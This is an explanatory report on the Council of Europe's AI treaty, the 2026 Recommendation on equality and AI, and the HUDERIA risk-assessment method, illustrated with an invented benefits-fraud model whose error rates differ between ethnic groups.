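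In March 2024, Equinet still listed independent oversight and an effective way to contest AI decisions among the missing elements. It overstated the second gap, because that month's draft already had Article 14's rules on information and complaints. But those rules have serious limits. Article 14 requires remedies only "to the extent" that a party's international obligations already require them, and only if they are consistent with its domestic legal system. Information about how a hiring tool works may also leave out how many women and men it rejected, which the woman in the example needs to know.

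The European Court of Human Rights can make up for some of this. If national courts fail the woman, she may be able to bring a case against the state for not protecting her, and the judgment would be binding. But she would still need evidence, and people in Canada or Japan can't sue their own governments there.

### The general wording of the duties

Many of the treaty's duties are to "adopt or maintain measures", and several apply only "as appropriate". Under Article 16(4), each party must assess the need for a ban or moratorium only for uses of AI that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a government sees no problem with software that guesses people's ethnic origin from their faces, that provision does not require it to ban the software. Equinet had asked for unambiguous criteria for such "red lines".

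Critics worry that if each government decides what a duty requires, the treaty will mean different things in different countries, and a reluctant government can claim to comply without changing anything. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the European Data Protection Supervisor also had concerns about the treaty's scope, clarity and prohibitions. The Supervisor monitors data protection in the EU's institutions and had representatives on the EU's negotiating team.

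CAHAI anticipated some of these objections in 2020, when it made the case for a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets broad principles and leaves much of the implementation to each state. As Stoyanova summarises the argument, detailed obligations for AI might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to join a framework convention.

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations, and five states from outside Europe have signed the treaty: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Flexible wording may have helped to win their signatures, but none of the five has ratified the treaty, so it does not yet bind them.

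Defenders can also point to stronger law outside the treaty. Article 21 preserves people's rights under national law and other treaties, and Article 22 lets a party give wider protection. Stoyanova argues that abstract duties aren't necessarily weak, because states must fulfil them consistently with human rights law. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the treaty doesn't sort systems into levels of risk, which Stoyanova attributes to its greater abstraction rather than to weaker obligations. Stoyanova also expects the treaty's principles, including non-discrimination, to guide the development of human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often uses other treaties to interpret the European Convention.

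This defence depends on how human rights law develops. The treaty's general duties take their content from human rights standards, which Stoyanova acknowledges are not yet precise on AI. Governments therefore have wide discretion until courts fill in the detail.

In early December 2026, the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) reported a warning from its equality committee that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". The committee called for stronger regulation to protect women and girls.

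### The 2026 Recommendation on equality and AI

Another reply to the critics is that later instruments can add the missing detail. The Committee of Ministers, meeting at deputies' level, adopted one such instrument, a Recommendation on equality and AI, on 4 March 2026 (Council of Europe, *Ministers’ Deputies Decisions*, 2026).

A joint expert committee of CDADI and GEC drafted the text, chaired by Käthlin Sander, who had represented GEC in CAHAI's drafting group in 2020. The public could comment on a draft in March and April 2025, and the experts worked with EU governments and the European Commission to keep the text compatible with the AI Act. CDADI sent it to the Committee of Ministers after a joint session with GEC in November 2025. The Council of Europe's *12th Plenary Meeting* (2025), CDADI's report on that meeting, calls the text a compromise "after very intense negotiations".

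Support was broad but not complete. One member state made a declaration at the joint session, and another reserved the right to make a statement to the Committee of Ministers. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), Bulgaria and Hungary had already submitted statements when EU governments agreed on their common position.

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026) covers public and private actors and does not let states choose between regimes. It lists grounds of discrimination, including disability, age, sexual orientation and gender identity, which CAI had removed from draft Article 17. It also names intersectional discrimination and discrimination by proxy.

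If the state in the hiring example followed the Recommendation, the retailer would have to assess the risks to equality before using the tool, document relevant activities, and tell the woman what part the tool played in the decision. The state would consider giving the equality body a right to test the tool. If the woman alleged that the retailer had taken no steps against bias, a court might make the retailer disprove discrimination. This is close to the presumption of bias that Bartoletti and Xenidis proposed in 2023. States should also consider collective claims, and they may assess whether to introduce strict liability, which would make companies liable without proof of fault.

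The Recommendation also addresses several of the networks' requests from 2023. Under it, equality bodies should have enough money and technical support and, where appropriate in the national context, should be able to receive complaints and go to court. However, states may decide whether these bodies can rule on complaints.

None of this is binding. States "should ensure" effective sanctions and remedies, but need only "consider" letting equality bodies test systems. The text is addressed to the 46 member states, so it adds nothing for people in the United States or Japan. States also don't have to apply it to activities that "directly concern" national security interests, though this exemption is narrower than the treaty's, which uses the words "related to".

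CDADI has set up a working group to help states put the Recommendation into practice. According to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*, CDADI plans to compile promising practices or develop tools with GEC during its current mandate, which runs to 2027.

### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

The treaty was not yet in force in December 2026. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October. The EU had ratified on 15 May 2026, and Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June.

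Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can take effect. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, including three from member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. Until then, it has no parties in the legal sense and binds nobody.

The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states. Of the Council of Europe's other 19 members, 15 have signed. The exceptions are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

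Three signatories have declared how they will deal with private companies. Norway and the EU will apply Chapters II to VI to them, the EU mainly through the AI Act, as the European Commission (2025) had proposed. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The remaining 18 have made no declaration and can wait until they ratify to do so. They include the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies.

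## How the HUDERIA method assesses discrimination

People often can't tell that an AI system has discriminated against them, so it is important to check for discrimination before the system is used. Article 16 of the Council of Europe treaty requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of the severity and probability of possible harm, continue throughout a system's lifecycle, and include monitoring and documentation. "Where appropriate", they must also include testing before first use and consider the views of people whose rights may be affected.

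States have a wide choice of how to assess the risks of AI systems. According to the Council of Europe commentary, a state can sort systems into risk categories by law, have the organisations that build or use them carry out assessments, or do both. It can also limit assessments to certain kinds of system.

### A voluntary method and its origin

HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method, is one way to assess the risks and impacts of AI systems. It has no legal effect, nobody has to use it, and CAI did not intend it as an aid to interpreting the treaty. The preface to its second part adds that HUDERIA "is not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*, a Council of Europe news item on an expert meeting in February 2026, nevertheless describes the method as supporting the treaty's implementation. A state may borrow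 from HUDERIA, but doing so doesn't prove that it has complied with Article 16.

The method goes back to CAHAI's Policy Development Group, which also drafted the 2020 feasibility study. The group asked the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, for a proposal. The resulting proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), included a template of questions for assessors. One question was whether some people have characteristics that make them more vulnerable to a particular harm. CAI later kept this question almost word for word. The template also referred assessors to an "Impact Gravity Table" that described harms. CAI has not published an equivalent.

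CAI adopted the HUDERIA Methodology, which sets out the steps of an assessment, on 28 November 2024. A year later it adopted the first part of the HUDERIA Model, a collection of questions and examples to help assessors. Both appear in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The Model so far covers only the first step. CDNET, the committee that took over the work, was due in 2026 to add material on consulting affected people and dividing responsibilities.

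### An invented example

The following case is invented. A national benefits office wants to use a model to flag claims for possible fraud, and plans to suspend payments to everyone it flags until a caseworker has investigated. The office tests the model on 20,000 claimants whom it knows to be honest. Half belong to group A, the ethnic majority, and half to group B, an ethnic minority. The model wrongly flags 2% of group A and 6% of group B:

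- Group A: 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 people
- Group B: 10,000 × 0.06 = 600 people

Overall, the model wrongly flags 800 of the 20,000, or 4%. Group B makes up half of the honest claimants but three quarters of those wrongly flagged. The office can see this only because it has data on claimants' ethnic origin. The model does not use those data, but it uses postcodes and recent changes of address.

### Step 1: context-based risk analysis

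A team in the organisation that builds or uses the system usually carries out the assessment. The team begins by describing the system's purpose, its data and the role humans play. It also notes who may be affected, which protected characteristics they have, and whether anyone has already checked for bias.

It then looks for risk factors, meaning conditions that go along with a higher chance of harm whether or not they cause it. The Model adds most of its detail here, and several of its questions concern discrimination. In the benefits case, the team might answer them as follows:

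- *Does the field have a history of discrimination that the system could repeat?* Inspectors used to investigate group B's neighbourhoods more often.
- *Are the data accurate and representative, and did the people who labelled them introduce bias?* The model learned from those inspectors' findings, so it had more examples of fraud from group B's neighbourhoods.
- *Could any of the data stand in for a protected characteristic?* Postcodes could, and perhaps changes of address.
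- *Do error rates differ between groups?* They do, but a report that gave only the overall rate would hide it.
- *Could the way staff use the system make bias worse?* Busy caseworkers may assume that a flagged claimant is guilty.

The questions about proxies fill a gap in the treaty's commentary.

Next, the team maps the possible harms. The Model lists 17 areas of concern, one of which is equality and non-discrimination. CAI gives 17 examples of protected characteristics under that heading, including age, disability, sexual orientation, gender identity and immigration status. It had removed a comparable list from the draft treaty in 2023. Another area, social protection, covers the use of AI to detect wrongly paid benefits. CAI warns that mistakes there can have severe consequences and often affect people in vulnerable situations, so the office should notice the risk.

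CAI defines bias as output that is "skewed in a way that is unfair". It considers discrimination likely when the bias relates to a protected characteristic and someone acts on the output. Here, the office would do so by suspending payments.

This step ends with triage, in which the team decides whether to continue. It can drop the system if the risks outweigh the benefits, or end the assessment early if the possible harms are "insignificant or unlikely". To help the team decide, CAI provides "zero questions", such as whether an existing process would work better and whether the effects would be equitable across groups.

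The benefits office could compare the model with random checks. If it checked 4% of all claimants at random, it would still investigate 800 honest people, but with no disparity, since 400 would come from each group. Random checks would probably find less fraud, though, and HUDERIA doesn't specify how much extra fraud detection would justify the disparity. It also sets no threshold, so a less careful office could call the 4% overall rate insignificant and end the assessment.

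### Step 2: stakeholder engagement

If the office continues, it can choose to consult people whom the system may affect. CAI suggests including those who are disproportionately at risk and those with little influence over the system, and recommends making consultations inclusive and gender-sensitive. The assessors should also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice.

If nobody on the office's team belongs to group B, the team may see frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud. Claimants from group B could explain that local landlords offer them only short leases, so they have to move often. The team would then have a reason to doubt the model's use of address changes, which it could not have learned from the error rates alone.

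The office decides whom to invite, how to consult them and what to do with their answers. It can consider limits on time and money, so it can easily settle for a short online survey that claimants without internet access won't see.

### Step 3: risk and impact assessment

The team now works out how each harm could occur and judges it by four factors. Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity.

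| Factor | Meaning | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | Loss of income during the investigation, which is worse for people without savings |
| Scope | How many people suffer it and for how long, including the share of each group | 200 people in group A and 600 in group B, for as long as investigations take |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier situation, and with how much effort | Back payments restore the income but not a home lost over unpaid rent |
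| Probability | How likely the harm is | Almost certain for the office as a whole; 2% for an honest claimant in group A and 6% in group B |

The Model illustrates scope with examples that range from a small charity's chatbot to an identity platform used by more than 50 million people. It has no scoring scale for the other factors and no formula for combining them. The team may use numbers, a risk matrix or its own judgment.

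Its choice can decide the result, since two assessors could both follow the method and rate the same risk differently. One might rate it as high, reasoning that some claimants will lose their homes and that wrong flags are certain to occur. Another might rate it as moderate, reasoning that most suspensions are temporary and that 94% of honest claimants in group B are safe.

The definition of exposure could add to the problem. CAI defines exposure as the share of a group that a system harms, and calls it low when that share is a small fraction. An assessor could therefore describe exposure as low in both groups even though it is three times as high in group B. The label would then hide the difference between the groups, which matters most for discrimination.

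### Step 4: the mitigation plan

CAI ranks the possible responses from most to least preferred: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier situation, and compensate them. The benefits office could avoid most of the harm by continuing to pay claimants while it investigates. If it insists on suspensions, it could require a caseworker to review each flag first. If this review caught half of the wrong flags in each group, the office would suspend 100 honest claimants in group A and 300 in group B. Fewer people would suffer, but the ratio between the groups would still be three to one.

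To narrow the gap, the office has to change the model. Suppose it retrains the model without data on address changes, and group B's error rate falls to 3% while group A's stays at 2%. With the caseworker review, the office would suspend payments to 100 honest people in group A and 150 in group B. It could quickly restore payments to anyone it still harms and compensate claimants who have lost a home.

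Under the method, the office decides whether the remaining gap is acceptable, though CAI reminds assessors to consider their legal obligations at this point. A court could still find that the office discriminated, even if it completed the assessment carefully.

The plan should also name the people responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, explain how claimants can seek a remedy. CAI notes that information about the system can make remedies easier to use.

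### Repeated review

An assessment can go out of date when the data, the system or its surroundings change. The office therefore needs a plan for monitoring the model for as long as it is in use. In the benefits case, the main danger is the feedback loop that CAHAI described in 2020, which could raise group B's error rate again if the office retrains the model on its own investigations. A rise from 3% to 5% would mean 500 wrong flags instead of 300, before any caseworker review.

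CAI recommends more frequent checks in fast-changing conditions but sets no interval and no trigger for a new assessment. The office could set its own, for instance by reopening the assessment whenever the groups' error rates differ by more than one percentage point. Otherwise, it may not notice the rise.

### The Ukrainian pilot and early use

In *From Treaty to Practice*, Leslie and Klymchuk describe a pilot that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation ran in 2024 and 2025. It began with a national webinar in September 2024, before CAI adopted the final Methodology. Each company had a mentor with legal expertise. The companies' products included a video analytics platform, tools for people managing autism or recovering from trauma, a career planning system, a fitness app and software that fills in doctors' reports.

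The companies asked for basic training in human rights and for a tool that would also check compliance with the EU's AI Act. They also wanted more concrete examples to help them judge how severe a risk was for different groups of people. The two assessors in the benefits case disagreed on this judgment, so the difficulty seems to arise in practice too. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, a programme for testing AI products.

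Leslie and Klymchuk conclude that the pilot shows how to put the method into practice. They don't report how many discrimination risks the companies found, whether any company changed its product, or whether error rates fell. They also have a stake in the project, since Leslie belongs to the research team that helped develop HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister. The pilot shows that companies can work through the method with a mentor's help, but there is no evidence yet that doing so reduces discrimination.

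There is little evidence of wider use. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* describes a three-day training course for around 90 people in June 2025. According to the Council of Europe (2026), several organisations seeking observer status with CDNET in 2026 said they use or draw on HUDERIA as a model. Their applications gave them a reason to mention it, and drawing on a method can involve using very little of it. Participants at the February 2026 expert meeting discussed an online tool, which might help organisations that have no mentor.

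### Whether the equality committees contributed

CDADI and GEC knew about HUDERIA while CAI was developing it. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 1st meeting*, on their joint expert committee's session in February 2024, records that a CAI representative gave a brief update on the method. The Council of Europe also reports that the secretariat gave the experts further news of it at their second meeting, in September 2024, and told them at the third, in February 2025, that CAI had adopted it. These entries don't mention any advice from the experts on the method.

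The experts had ways to pass on comments. Constance Kaempfer, a Swiss member of CAI, also sat on the joint committee, and Nele Roekens, a legal adviser at the Belgian equality body Unia, was one of its independent experts. GEC had also taken part in the CAHAI group that commissioned the original proposal. But no known document attributes any part of HUDERIA to CDADI, GEC or an equality body.

CDADI's plenary on 27 and 28 November 2024 overlapped with the adoption of the Methodology. The Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting, 27-28 November 2024 Report* (2024) lists decisions that include guidance on the draft Recommendation on equality and AI, but none on HUDERIA. This fits CDADI's earlier preference for an instrument of its own.

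Equality bodies have no named role in the method either, although in March 2024 Equinet had called them "well placed to support the implementation" of the treaty. CAI advises assessors to consider bringing in outside experts, for example in human rights law.

### Self-assessment, missing thresholds and voluntary use

In the benefits case, the office that wants to save money also judges how much harm its model does. It can choose a favourable test, consult few people and rate the risk as moderate. HUDERIA does not require an outsider to check the result.

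In the method's defence, the office knows its system and data best, and an outsider would need its help anyway. CAI also recommends a team with varied expertise, public reporting of the findings and, in the Model, independent review. A written assessment gives a court or supervisor something to examine. If the office recorded the 6% error rate and did nothing, the document could help a claimant prove discrimination. The strength of this defence depends on outside scrutiny, which HUDERIA leaves to national law. The treaty's commentary says only that testing "may include" access for independent auditors.

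The lack of thresholds is harder to defend. Article 16 was meant to enable a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria", but two offices could use HUDERIA on the same model and reach opposite conclusions. CAI kept the method flexible because contexts and legal systems differ. A gap of four percentage points matters more when people lose their income than when they see less relevant advertisements, and a fixed limit could encourage organisations to stop improving once they had met it. CAI could address both concerns without a universal limit by publishing worked examples for particular sectors, which is close to what the Ukrainian companies requested. States can also set their own thresholds.

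Another problem is that HUDERIA is voluntary, and the organisations with the most to hide have the least reason to use it. CAI can reply that the duty to manage risks lies in Article 16, which will bind every party whether or not it uses HUDERIA. A voluntary method is also easier to combine with other systems, such as the fundamental rights assessments under the EU's AI Act. A state can still make it compulsory, for example for companies that sell AI to public authorities. But until the treaty enters into force, a benefits office has to assess its model for discrimination only if some other law requires it.
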